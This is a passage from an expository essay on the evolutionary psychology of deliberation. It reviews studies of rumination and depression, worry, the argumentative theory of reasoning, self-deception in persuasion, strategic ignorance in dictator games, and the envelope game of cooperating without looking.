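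Another difficulty is that these studies compare rumination with distraction. *Rumination Versus Distraction* reports that in the first experiments, distraction reduced sadness while rumination left it about the same, so part of the difference may be a benefit of distraction. *Is Trait Rumination Associated with the Ability to Generate Effective Problem Solving Strategies?* summarizes other experiments in which rumination did worsen the mood of people who were already low.

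The content of rumination also matters. Ciesla and Roberts (2007) put people in a sad mood and randomly assigned them to ruminate or distract themselves. Rumination was more strongly linked to low mood among those who reported many negative thoughts. On this account, repetition amplifies the thoughts already present. Timing matters too. University of Maine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment by Lira Yoon and Jutta Joormann in which people watched an upsetting clip. Those who distracted themselves straight afterwards were better at looking for solutions, even if they then ruminated.

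The style of thought may matter most. *In the here and now* reports a finding by Watkins and Moulds that depressed people became better at solving social problems when they focused on themselves concretely, for example on how they felt inside. In rumination experiments, people are usually told to think about causes and meanings, which are more abstract. If concrete attention to oneself helps and abstract attention harms, these experiments are evidence only against thinking about distress abstractly.

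### Following people over time

Results from eight minutes in a laboratory may be poor evidence about months of rumination. Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) cite a study of recently bereaved people in which those who tended to ruminate were more depressed over the next six months, even after the researchers controlled for initial mood. In *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), Nolen-Hoeksema and two colleagues conclude that rumination predicts the onset of depression more consistently than its duration. Rumination that comes before depression may help to cause it. But someone whose marriage is failing could start to ruminate before she is depressed enough for a diagnosis.

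Later researchers split rumination into brooding, which is passively comparing one's situation with an unmet standard, and reflection, which is deliberately trying to solve the problem by thinking. *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression?* cites several studies in which brooding predicted more depression six months to a year later, while reflection predicted less or was unrelated to it.

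Andrews and Thomson point to studies finding that people who regularly distract themselves recover from depression no sooner than others, and sometimes later. If rumination only prolonged depression, they should recover sooner. But the studies did not assign people to use distraction, and those with the most persistent depression may have the most reason to seek it.

*Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* (Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues, 2020), which Andrews co-wrote, is the most direct test with patients. It compared 85 people in hospital for depression with 49 healthy people in weeks 1, 5 and 16 of the patients' treatment. The table gives the averages for the first week.

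| Measure (possible range) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression (0–60) | 27.1 | 1.9 |
| Number of current problems (0–14) | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| How complex the problems seemed (8–32) | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| Thinking about causes (3–12) | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Thinking about solutions (3–12) | 6.7 | 6.6 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the patients reported more complex problems than healthy people did, and over three times as many. They also thought more about causes, but no more about solutions, even though they had more problems to solve. Sevcikova and colleagues see this as a sign that severe depression leaves problem solving intact. The finding is also weak support for the idea that depression exists to promote problem solving.

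Patients who thought more about solutions in week 1 were less depressed in week 5. Each extra point on the scale for this kind of thinking went with a depression score about 1.5 points lower, after controlling for initial depression and number of problems. This result excluded four unusual patients, and with them included it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). By week 16 there was no clear effect. Thinking about solutions did not reliably predict full remission at either time, or whether patients would see their problems as less complex. All the patients were taking medication and receiving other treatment, so the study could not show whether analysis brings recovery by itself.

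### Worries that do not come true

It is hard to judge whether rumination works because a question such as "why am I like this?" has no date by which it will be answered. Many worries are about something that would happen by a certain date, so researchers can check whether it did. In LaFreniere and Newman's *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition whose main symptom is excessive worry that is hard to control, wrote down their worries for 10 days. They then recorded what happened over a total of 30 days, and independent raters coded the results. Aleteia's *Study suggests most of our worries aren't well founded* (2021) reports that 91.4% of the worries did not come true. The most common result for an individual participant was that none of them did.

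This high rate of false alarms does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Under the smoke detector principle, if 8.6% of worries come true and worrying would prevent the harm, a worry is worthwhile whenever the harm is at least 12 times as bad as the worrying. Many things people worry about, such as a parent's illness or the loss of a job, are far worse than that. A worry can also fail to come true because it led someone to prevent the harm. If someone worries about missing a train, leaves early and catches it, her worry counts as untrue.

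Some evidence suggests that worry and anxiety can be useful in this way. Inverse reports that women who worry moderately are more likely to go for cancer screening than women who worry a little or a lot. Andrews and Thomson cite a study in which people with anxious personalities were less likely to die in accidents. These benefits serve the person as well as her fitness, and they do not seem to keep growing as people worry more.

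A more telling result is that LaFreniere and Newman's participants expected their worries to come true much more often than they did. A low threshold for alarm would explain why people think about unlikely dangers, but not why they think those dangers are likely. People can be cautious without believing anything false, as McKay and Efferson argued about other biases. The participants may have been estimating what would happen if they took no precautions, which would make their forecasts less mistaken than they look. But if the forecasts were wrong, the participants worried more than their own goals justified, even if they gave distress no more weight than it has in natural selection.

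Such a belief can survive for years because worry seems to work. *Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry and Generalized Anxiety Disorder Symptoms* explains that the things people fear rarely happen, so a period of worry usually ends well, which can strengthen the habit. Some people with generalized anxiety disorder even feel that worrying about something makes it less likely. Here the habit comes partly from learning within one lifetime, and relief strengthens it whether or not the worry did any good.

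### Changing the habit

Metacognitive therapy, developed by the psychologist Adrian Wells, works on people's beliefs about worry. *Generalized anxiety disorder and online intelligence* explains his view that patients choose to worry because they think it will help them cope. Their worries are similar in content to other people's but harder to control. In *Characteristics of worry in Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Hirsch, Mathews and colleagues (2013) compared patients with heavy worriers who did not have the disorder. The patients had more negative beliefs about worry and more frequent intrusive thoughts. This fits the idea that beliefs about worry help turn a common habit into an illness, but more severe worry could also cause the negative beliefs.

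*Psychological interventions for generalized anxiety disorder* (Krzikalla, Morina and colleagues, 2023) reports that numerous randomized trials support metacognitive therapy, standard cognitive behavioural therapy, and methods that teach people to tolerate uncertainty. Treatment can therefore reduce excessive worry, so whatever selection contributed to the habit, it did not fix its level. But because treatments with different targets all work, their success is poor evidence about what caused the worry.

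Recording worries may help by turning vague dread into a prediction that can be proved wrong. In LaFreniere and Newman's study, participants who recorded more evidence that their worries were wrong improved more. This is a correlation among 29 people, but we would expect it if false predictions were keeping the worry going.

The trials for depression are harder to interpret. Andrews and Thomson describe one in which Neil Jacobson and his colleagues randomly assigned depressed people to full cognitive behavioural therapy, a version without some of its parts, or only the part that gets people active and engaged with others. All three groups did equally well. Andrews and Thomson infer that changing how patients think may not be what helps, and that therapists should encourage rumination and help solve the problem behind it. But activity also interrupts rumination, so the result fits their opponents'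 view too.

Better support for the hypothesis that depression is an adaptation comes from controlled experiments in which writing about painful subjects reduced depressive symptoms. But writing about a particular event for a limited time differs from going over it in bed every night. *Is depression an evolutionary adaptation?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2009) calls the evidence for the hypothesis insubstantial and objects to using it to turn doctors away from drugs that seem to help. The objection about drugs would hold even if rumination did improve evolutionary fitness.

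### Costly service, malfunction or by-product

Rumination might serve fitness while leaving the person worse off, though the analytical rumination hypothesis does not imply this by itself. The woman with the unfaithful husband also wants a good solution, so thinking that finds one serves both her and her genes. The conflict would be over how much distress a better solution justifies. As with false alarms, she minds the distress itself, so she might prefer a slightly worse decision after a week to a better one after three months.

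For severe depression, even the benefit to fitness is doubtful. Psychiatric Times points out that people with major depression are 20 times more likely than others to kill themselves, and that depression reduces sexual desire and is associated with poorer care of children. Andrews and Thomson agree that the benefits must have outweighed substantial costs, but they measure neither. The objection is weaker for a few days of low mood.

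Rumination might instead be a useful mechanism gone wrong. If so, some forms or amounts of it should help and others harm, and the studies of concrete thought, reflection and moderate worry roughly suggest this. An unlucky history could make the mechanism go wrong. In *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, Patten (2018) simulated agents that became depressed when stress passed a threshold, and that adjusted the threshold to how often severe events occurred. An agent that met four severe events in the first five years and none in the next five kept a low threshold and had many needless episodes of depression. The agent was following a rule that did well in most of the environments Patten tried, much as Meacham and Bergstrom's over-anxious foxes followed a generally good rule.

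A third possibility is that rumination has no function. Yarkoni, in *what's adaptive about depression?*, notes that other mammals do not seem to ruminate over complex problems. He finds it more plausible that low mood has an older purpose, such as signalling defeat. Rumination could then be a by-product of that state in an animal with language and a long memory. Andrews and Thomson reply that the symptoms of depression work together too well to protect analysis for this to be chance. However, depressed people may sleep or eat either more or less than usual, and may be sluggish or restless. Andrews and Thomson suggest that people become sluggish in places that suit thinking and restless in places that do not. Until someone confirms that prediction, their argument is weak.

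On present evidence, the most harmful rumination and worry are best explained as malfunctions of a useful mechanism, but most of the studies measured mood or performance on artificial tasks. Andrews and Thomson propose a better experiment, which would randomly assign people in a real conflict with someone close to them to a therapy that encourages rumination or one that works against it. The researchers would then see who got what they wanted without destroying the relationship. If the people who ruminated less felt better but handled the conflict worse, rumination would be useful despite the distress, and the researchers could ask them whether they would have accepted feeling worse to handle the conflict better. If they felt better and handled the conflict just as well, the extra thinking was wasted. To tell a malfunction from a by-product, the researchers would also need to test whether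 shorter or more concrete rumination helped people more than none.

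## Reasoning as a tool for persuading others

According to the argumentative theory of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments that convince others and judge the arguments others give them. They set out the theory in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) and developed it in their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*. People who lie awake going over a quarrel often end up rehearsing what they will say to the other person, which on this view is close to what reasoning is for. If they are right, someone who reasons alone to find the truth is following a deliberation policy that evolved for discussion.

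### Why speakers give reasons

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean being aware of both a conclusion and a reason to accept it. People reach most of their conclusions without knowing how, as when they see at a glance that a friend is annoyed.

The theory starts from the problem that people depend on what others tell them, but speakers can gain by misleading them. Listeners could protect themselves by believing only those they trust, but they would then miss useful information from everyone else. A speaker they don't trust can still start from something they already accept and show that her conclusion follows. Because listeners can check the argument themselves, the speaker persuades more people and the listeners learn more without being fooled more often.

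If reasoning evolved to persuade others, we would expect people to look mostly for arguments that support their own side, which psychologists call confirmation bias or own-side bias. We would also expect them to settle for weak arguments when they speak, because they can offer better ones if the listener objects. But they should be stricter with other people's arguments, since accepting a bad one may mislead them. A group whose members disagree should therefore reason better than the same people would alone.

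Settling for a weak argument can make sense in conversation, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a speaker's argument contains a serious mistake, and she loses 10 points if nobody catches it. Checking the argument first uses up 1 point and reveals half of such mistakes. If she is alone, checking saves her 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 points on average, so it is worthwhile. If a listener would catch 90% of the mistakes, checking saves her only 0.2 points, so she should speak without checking. A policy suited to conversation would therefore make her stop deliberating too soon when she is alone.

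### The card task, alone and in company

The most striking evidence comes from the card selection task, which Stanovich and West also used. In one version, the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, participants should turn over only the E and the 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break it. They don't need to turn over the 4, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4, apparently because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers.

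When the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, people still tend to pick the E and the 4, which is now correct. Mercier and Sperber therefore think own-side bias comes in only after the first choice, when people look for reasons to justify the cards they picked instead of checking whether they picked the right ones.

Only about 10% of people solve the standard version alone. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists three experiments in which groups did far better. Success rates were about 9% for individuals and 70% for groups in the first, 9% and 50% in the second, and 20% and 63% in the third.

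Groups would do somewhat better than individuals even if they only adopted the answer of a member who had already solved the problem. If 9% of people can solve it alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. A success rate of 70% suggests that many groups found an answer that none of their members had at the start. As Mercier and Sperber explain, several people may each be partly right, and the group can keep the parts that survive criticism.

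They also reject the simpler explanation that members defer to whoever seems cleverest, because transcripts show that most changed their minds only after someone had convinced them that they were wrong. They reject the idea that people just try harder in company, because groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow, and paying individuals for correct answers does not help much.

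Individuals do better when they want the rule to be false. In a 2002 experiment, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. More than half of the participants who belonged to the group and disliked the stereotype chose the right cards, compared with less than 20% of the others. The participants evidently had the ability to solve the problem, but most people don't use that ability on a rule they don't want to disprove.

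But argument may not be the only thing that helps. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* describes experiments that used the same task but replaced discussion with competitive auctions. Participants learned as much from the auctions as others did from working in groups, mainly because they pooled information and could see from their payoffs how they were doing. People may therefore need some way to discover that they are wrong, and either an opponent's argument or a loss of money can provide it.

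### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In a normal discussion, other people's arguments differ from our own in quality as well as origin. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) removed the difference in quality by giving people their own arguments and attributing them to someone else.

In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems online and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different one, supposedly from another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the reminder falsely gave participants an answer they had not chosen, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. The false reminder gave the right answer to participants who had been wrong, and a common wrong answer to those who had been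 right.

About half of the participants later said they had noticed the swap. Trouche and colleagues focused on the rest, who rejected their own arguments 56% of the time. In a second experiment with 174 people, participants gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could change their answer before the swap. Those who did not notice the swap rejected their own arguments 58% of the time. The table shows how often people who missed the swap rejected their own answer.

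| Situation | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying their own answer, second experiment | 20% | 24% |
| Judging it as someone else's, first experiment | 66% | 41% |
| Judging it as someone else's, second experiment | 69% | 43% |

Writing a justification did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but judging the same argument when they thought it was a stranger's did. The overall rejection rate is less informative, because people could reject the argument simply by keeping the answer they believed was theirs, and reluctance to change their minds could explain much of it. That reluctance would not by itself explain why they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. But in the last stage they had two competing answers in front of them, which might have helped them spot wrong answers even if they had known which argument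 was their own.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the further doubt that people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention, since those who noticed it tended to have done well on the problems. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had answered correctly noticed the swap, compared with 30% of those who had not. The results may therefore provide little evidence about better reasoners. However, inattention would not explain why the people who missed the swap judged arguments better when they thought the arguments were someone else's.

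Some participants may also have noticed the swap without saying so. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people were more likely to point out such a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. In their second experiment, Trouche and colleagues had assured half the participants that they would be paid whatever they said, and this made no clear difference. But participants who were sure of being paid may still have assumed that the experimenter's record was right.

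Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test of whether people judge others' arguments more strictly because they distrust strangers. People received equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted a great deal, and the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. This fits the view that people look harder for flaws when they disagree with a conclusion.

### When everyone already agrees

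Critics objected in 2011 that groups often reason badly. Members may talk one another into a disastrous plan or leave a discussion with more extreme views. Mercier and Sperber reply that they expect debate to help people who disagree. If everyone holds the same view, each member adds arguments for it and nobody looks for flaws, so they all become more confident. When members disagree, discussion often brings them closer together.

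Massolo and colleagues found a case in which groups did worse than individuals. They asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether eight arguments were logically valid, either alone or in groups of three to five. On average, groups got 6.07 right and individuals got 5.70. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups averaged 0.99 right and individuals 1.22. In one of these, the premises were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is surely true, but the premises only prove that some famous women are not writers.

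The argumentative theory can explain this result, since few students would want to argue against a conclusion their whole group believes. But the explanation would be more convincing with evidence that these groups argued less. The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis seems to count each of the 120 students in groups separately. Each group gave joint answers, so there were at most 40 independent sets of answers.

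Disagreement alone is not enough to make people reason well. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost the same methods but reached opposite conclusions, and people rated the one they disagreed with as much worse. In politics, this bias often makes people's views more extreme, and the effect is easiest to observe among the most knowledgeable. Mercier and Sperber say that such people already have an opinion to defend, so they try to refute opposing evidence. In a review of research on collaborative reasoning, Moshman also concludes that groups can be less rational than their members, and stresses respect for reasons and for other people.

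Discussion should therefore lead towards the truth when people start with different answers, care more about being right than about winning, and can recognise a good argument. Disputes about the death penalty often don't meet these conditions, but the card task meets them well, because someone can show the others exactly why the 7 matters.

Listeners benefit from arguments only if good ones persuade them more often than bad ones. If they could not tell the difference, they would do better to ignore arguments, and speakers would have no reason to offer any. The theory therefore does not predict that reasoning will fail to find the truth.

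### Whether argument is the main function

Solitary reasoning often works, and people use it for much more than preparing to speak. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people later used it for reflective thought and important decisions. If this use also affected reproduction, selection could have adapted reasoning to it.

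Mercier and Sperber do not rule this out, but they maintain that argument is the main function of reasoning. They point out that people who are alone still tend to reason as if two sides were debating, which a programmer designing a solitary reasoner would not need to include. They attribute the success of the few who solve the card task alone to a skill learned through practice. They also argue that the great achievements of science came from many people criticising one another over generations.

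Mercier and Sperber concede that reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify. The best test of their theory is therefore a case where the easiest decision to justify is not the best one. In one experiment, people could choose between a 2-ounce chocolate shaped like a cockroach, worth $2, and a half-ounce chocolate shaped like a heart, worth 50 cents. Although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more, 68% chose the cockroach. Mercier and Sperber think this is because disgust is harder to justify than a preference for more chocolate. They call the choice certainly wrong, which goes too far, since someone might reasonably want the more valuable chocolate. Their theory is better supported by evidence that people rely more on reasons when they know that others will learn of their decision.

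Other commentators suggest that people reason in order to plan, avoid regret or strengthen their resolve. Mercier and Sperber answer that planning and avoiding regret need not involve arguments, so they fall outside the theory's definition of reasoning. This is consistent, but it means the theory covers only part of deliberation. They also say that selection would have strengthened resolve directly instead of giving people a way to argue themselves into it. That reply is weak, since selection often builds on what already exists. They admit that other theories yield most of the same predictions, and claim only that their theory explains better why people reason as they do.

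The psychologist Christopher Wolfe objects that one-sided arguments are less persuasive. In his experiments, essays that mentioned the other side and rebutted it convinced readers more. If own-side bias evolved to help people persuade others, it should not make their arguments worse. Mercier and Sperber reply that writing essays is a trained skill, like writing novels. In conversation, the other person raises her own objections, and the speaker can wait to hear them before answering. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the bias may help little when nobody can answer back.

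Another difficulty is that own-side bias affects people of all abilities, whereas more able students were better at overriding their first response on several of Stanovich and West's tasks. The best reasoners should be less biased if reasoning evolved to find the truth, but one might expect them to be more biased if it evolved to win arguments. Mercier and Sperber discuss the idea that the bias comes from limited working memory, and reply that people readily find counterarguments to claims they dislike. Perhaps ability affects how well people argue but not which side they argue for. That would be compatible with the theory, though not predicted by it.

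### Winning agreement and wanting the truth

People often want to persuade others. Someone asking for a pay rise has good reason to think of arguments for it, so own-side bias helps her, just as it may have helped her ancestors reproduce. The bias can conflict with her goal when she wants to find something out.

In experiments by the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues, people took a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the test often gave false positives. Those with a good result gave this little weight, while those with a bad result used it as a reason to doubt the result, which would not have helped them if they really were ill.

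However, this does not show that the criteria diverge. A mistaken belief about her health could harm her reproduction as much as it harms her own plans. Mercier and Sperber argue that people prepare arguments in case someone challenges them. If people's ancestors usually discussed such matters with others, the bias did less harm then, and the trouble now comes from thinking alone.

An experiment on fairness comes closer to showing a divergence. Participants could take a short, enjoyable task and leave a long, hard one to someone else. Those who did so rated their behaviour as fairer than did the people who received the hard task. The difference disappeared when participants made these ratings while mentally occupied with something else, which suggests that they had been reasoning their way to an excuse. A good excuse may have protected their ancestors' reputations, even if the person making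 it sincerely wanted to be fair. Some theorists go further and suggest that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others. But the experiment did not measure whether excuses had lasting benefits, or how much the participants cared about being fair.

A person who wants the truth can use the same ability to argue against her own answer. In a 1980 experiment, people answered general knowledge questions, and those who then had to give reasons against their answers were much less overconfident than those who gave no reasons. Having to give reasons for their answers did not reduce overconfidence, probably because people think of supporting reasons anyway.

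## Self-deception and chosen ignorance

People who argue for one side often come to believe it, and they can protect the belief by not looking at any more evidence. A deliberation policy that stops early, or never starts, can benefit a person because others respond to what she believes and to whether she tried to find out, and because some things are painful to know. Without these effects, a further step of thought that takes no time or effort cannot make a careful reasoner worse off on average, since she can always ignore the result, so she would gain nothing by avoiding it.

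### Believing what one says

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes what she says doesn't show the signs that can give a liar away. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists three signs that Trivers identified: nervousness about being caught, seeming rehearsed from trying too hard to hide that nervousness, and the mental strain of holding back the truth while making up something plausible.

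Von Hippel and Trivers set out the theory at length in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They add that people may face less retribution for a falsehood they believed, and that overrating themselves lets people show more confidence than they have reason for, which has social advantages. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but they did not have better mental health or do better at sport. This favours a social explanation over the idea that people overrate themselves because it cheers or motivates them. However, boys who overrated their intelligence did not become more popular, and the researchers suggested only after seeing this result that intelligence mattered less to teenage boys.

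Self-deception can also seem impossible. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that philosophers traditionally modelled it on lying to someone else. A liar knows the truth, so a person who lies to herself seems to have to both know it and not know it. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind can keep conscious memories and attitudes apart from unconscious ones. In many cases a simpler answer is that the person stops looking before she finds the truth, so no part of her has to know it. For example, a woman who sells her car without having the engine checked can honestly say that she knows of no faults.

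### Stopping while the news is good

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied how people search for information before they try to persuade someone. According to Scientific American, 306 people online watched short videos of a fictional man called Mark and wrote a speech about him, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to make him seem likable, some unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they had formed. Some viewers first saw Mark behave well, such as by returning a wallet, and later saw him punch a friend, while others saw the bad behaviour first. They could stop watching at any break between videos.

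People who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner when the likable videos came first. They also thought better of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. People who had to criticise him showed the reverse pattern.

Stopping early was reasonable, since someone who has to write praise may need only a few good stories, but it can bias her later beliefs. Suppose each video is equally likely to be good or bad, and she watches until the good ones outnumber the bad ones or until she has seen three. Half the time the first video is good and she stops. One time in eight she sees a bad one and then two good ones. She therefore ends up with mostly good videos 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she always watched all three. A single video is weak evidence. If she gave it only the weight it deserved, her beliefs would still be right on average, so she goes wrong only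 if she forgets why she stopped.

The experiment is weaker evidence for Trivers's view of why self-deception persuades people. The participants wrote their speeches, so nobody could have noticed a nervous voice. Finding better arguments may also have made some participants both more convinced and more convincing. Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) gives better evidence, from two experiments with 688 people. Participants took an intelligence test, and some knew they would have to persuade others in conversation that they had done well. Those participants rated their chance of having done well 6 percentage points higher than those who did not know. Greater private confidence also made people more persuasive, through their behaviour as well as their words.

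### Fifteen minutes to change one's mind

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) looked for the effect at four international debating competitions. The organisers assigned debaters at random to argue for or against a motion, so the debaters knew that their assignment was no evidence about which side was right. They had 15 minutes to prepare, and 473 of them, from 58 countries, answered surveys just before and just after their debates.

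One motion was that the house regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, a result that would support the proposing side. They also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a prize. They also divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows how far, on average, the two sides' answers differed in the direction that favoured their own positions.

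| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's chances elsewhere (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first gap in donations could easily be due to chance. Only the online competitions measured confidence after the debate, and the gap there was already 6.9 points before it. Hearing the other side for an hour therefore made no reliable difference, although debaters could list more of the opposing arguments afterwards. Most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

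Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. On a question with the larger prize, debaters' expected winnings were about €2 lower than those of adjudicators, who had no side to defend. Experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts, but just as biased in their confidence. The adjudicators, many of them experienced debaters, predicted both effects reasonably well, so the bias persists in a community that knows about it. The bias was small, however, at about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies.

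Self-persuasion may not have helped the debaters much. Those whose beliefs before assignment suited their side scored slightly higher. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Outside competitions, the same habit could cost people money. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into underperforming funds that paid them commission, and that people in mortgage sales did worse with their own property investments than people outside the business. They offer self-persuasion as a speculative explanation. If they are right, beliefs that helped these people sell also led them to make poor investments of their own, which they are unlikely to have wanted.

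### Design feature or by-product

A false belief can be useful even if its falsehood is not why it evolved. *The Evolution of Misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) sets out three conditions a false belief must meet to count as adaptive. It must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, not just occasionally lucky. It must be a real belief rather than a cautious way of acting, a distinction that also arose with false alarms. And the benefit must come from the false belief itself, not from some other useful process that produces the belief as a side effect.

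Some car mirrors make objects look farther away than they are. Drivers benefit from the wider view, not from the error, so the mirror fails the last requirement. McKay and Dennett also imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night and corrects itself later in the day. Its owner does benefit from the error, but only until they notice it. McKay and Dennett conclude that, of the human examples they consider, only positive illusions meet all the requirements. These are overly favourable beliefs about oneself and one's prospects, such as the Australian boys' overconfidence in their athletic ability.

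The debaters' errors meet the second requirement fairly well, since they persisted even when debaters were paid for accuracy. The last requirement is harder to establish, because the own-side bias that Mercier and Sperber describe could produce such errors as a by-product, whether or not they help anyone. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Something else may therefore have contributed, though a count of arguments is a crude measure of what someone has been thinking about. Schwardmann and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between the two theories.

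A better test would vary the audience. If people deceive themselves to hide the signs of lying, they should do it more before facing a suspicious listener than before sending an anonymous text, even if they prepare the same arguments. If self-deception is a by-product of preparing arguments, the audience should make no difference.

Mercier told Scientific American that the term "self-deception" is misleading because no part of the mind deliberately fools another. This is a fair complaint about the name, but a rule for ending a search early could have the same effect without deliberate deception. He also thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run. This objection is more serious because neither an online speech nor a weekend of debating lasts long enough to show what happens when others discover the overconfidence.

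### Leaving a question unasked

Some people avoid information before they have any belief to protect. In 2007 the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment on giving. In the basic version, one person, called the dictator, could take $6 and leave an anonymous stranger $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Seventy-four percent of the dictators chose the equal split.

In the hidden version, the dictator knew what she would receive but not which of two sets of payments, chosen at random, applied to the stranger.

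| Choice | Dictator gets | Stranger gets, first set | Stranger gets, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator could find out for free which set applied by clicking a button. With the second set, A was better for both of them, so a considerate dictator had a good reason to check. Yet 44% of dictators did not check. When the first set applied, so that the real choice was the same as in the basic version, only 38% of dictators chose the equal split.

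Some people who didn't click the button weren't looking for an excuse. In the basic version, 26% took the $6 knowing what it did to the stranger, and people like that had no reason to click. But they would have taken the $6 anyway, so they can't explain why equal splits became so much rarer. The groups in this comparison had fewer than 20 people each, but later work supports the result. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering 6,531 participants in games of this type, found that 40% avoided the information when they could choose, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. People who chose to find out were 7 points more generous than people who got the information automatically, as one would expect if less generous people are less likely to ask.

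A dictator who doesn't click can keep the extra dollar and still think of herself as fair. Her ignorance serves her, at the stranger's expense, if that is what she wants, but it defeats her purpose if she sincerely wants to treat people fairly. Neither the games nor the experiment in which people left the harder task to someone else measures which of these goals matters more to the participant.

The same question arises when the bad news would be about oneself. Schwardmann and colleagues cite studies of people who avoid testing for serious diseases, and researchers have linked this behavior to a wish to avoid anxiety. If a disease has no treatment and someone would live the same way whatever the result, the test cannot improve her decisions and may bring years of dread, so declining it can be sensible by her own standard. If early treatment would save her life, declining is bad for her and,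 as with the saliva test, probably for her fitness too.

### Helping without checking the cost

Other people sometimes reward ignorance. A friend who agrees to help before hearing how long it will take seems more dependable than one who asks first. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with the envelope game, in which two players meet for a series of rounds, each with four steps.

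1. Chance puts a temptation in a sealed envelope. This is what the first player will get if she refuses to help. It is low with probability p and high otherwise.
2. She opens the envelope or leaves it sealed.
3. She helps or refuses.
4. The second player, who has seen both decisions, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability w.

When she helps, she gets a and he gets b. When she refuses, she gets the temptation, which is always more than a, and he loses d. If (1 − p)d is greater than pb, he would do better to leave than to stay with someone who helps only when the temptation is low.

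Suppose he leaves as soon as she opens an envelope or refuses to help. If she never looks and always helps, she gets a in every round, for an average total of a/(1 − w). If she looks, he will leave whatever she does next, so she may as well take the temptation. She therefore has no reason to look as long as

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × (low temptation) + (1 − p) × (high temptation)

She earns his trust by not looking only if the high temptation alone exceeds a/(1 − w). Otherwise she would help even after looking, so he would have no reason to mind if she looked.

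Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and b are both 1 and w is 0.9, so helping every time is worth 10 to her. The temptation is 2 nine times out of ten and 40 otherwise, averaging 5.8. Each refusal loses him 20 points. If she helped only when the temptation was low, he would lose an average of 1.1 points per round (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so he is right to leave if she looks. Opening the envelope takes no points from her directly, but it reduces what she can expect from 10 to 5.8.

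She also needs him to see that she has not looked. If she could open envelopes in secret and he stayed until she refused, she could help whenever the temptation was 2, take the 40 when it came, and expect about 26 in total. But he would lose by staying, so he should leave after the first round, and her expected total would fall back to 5.8. A promise not to look would not help if he could not check it.

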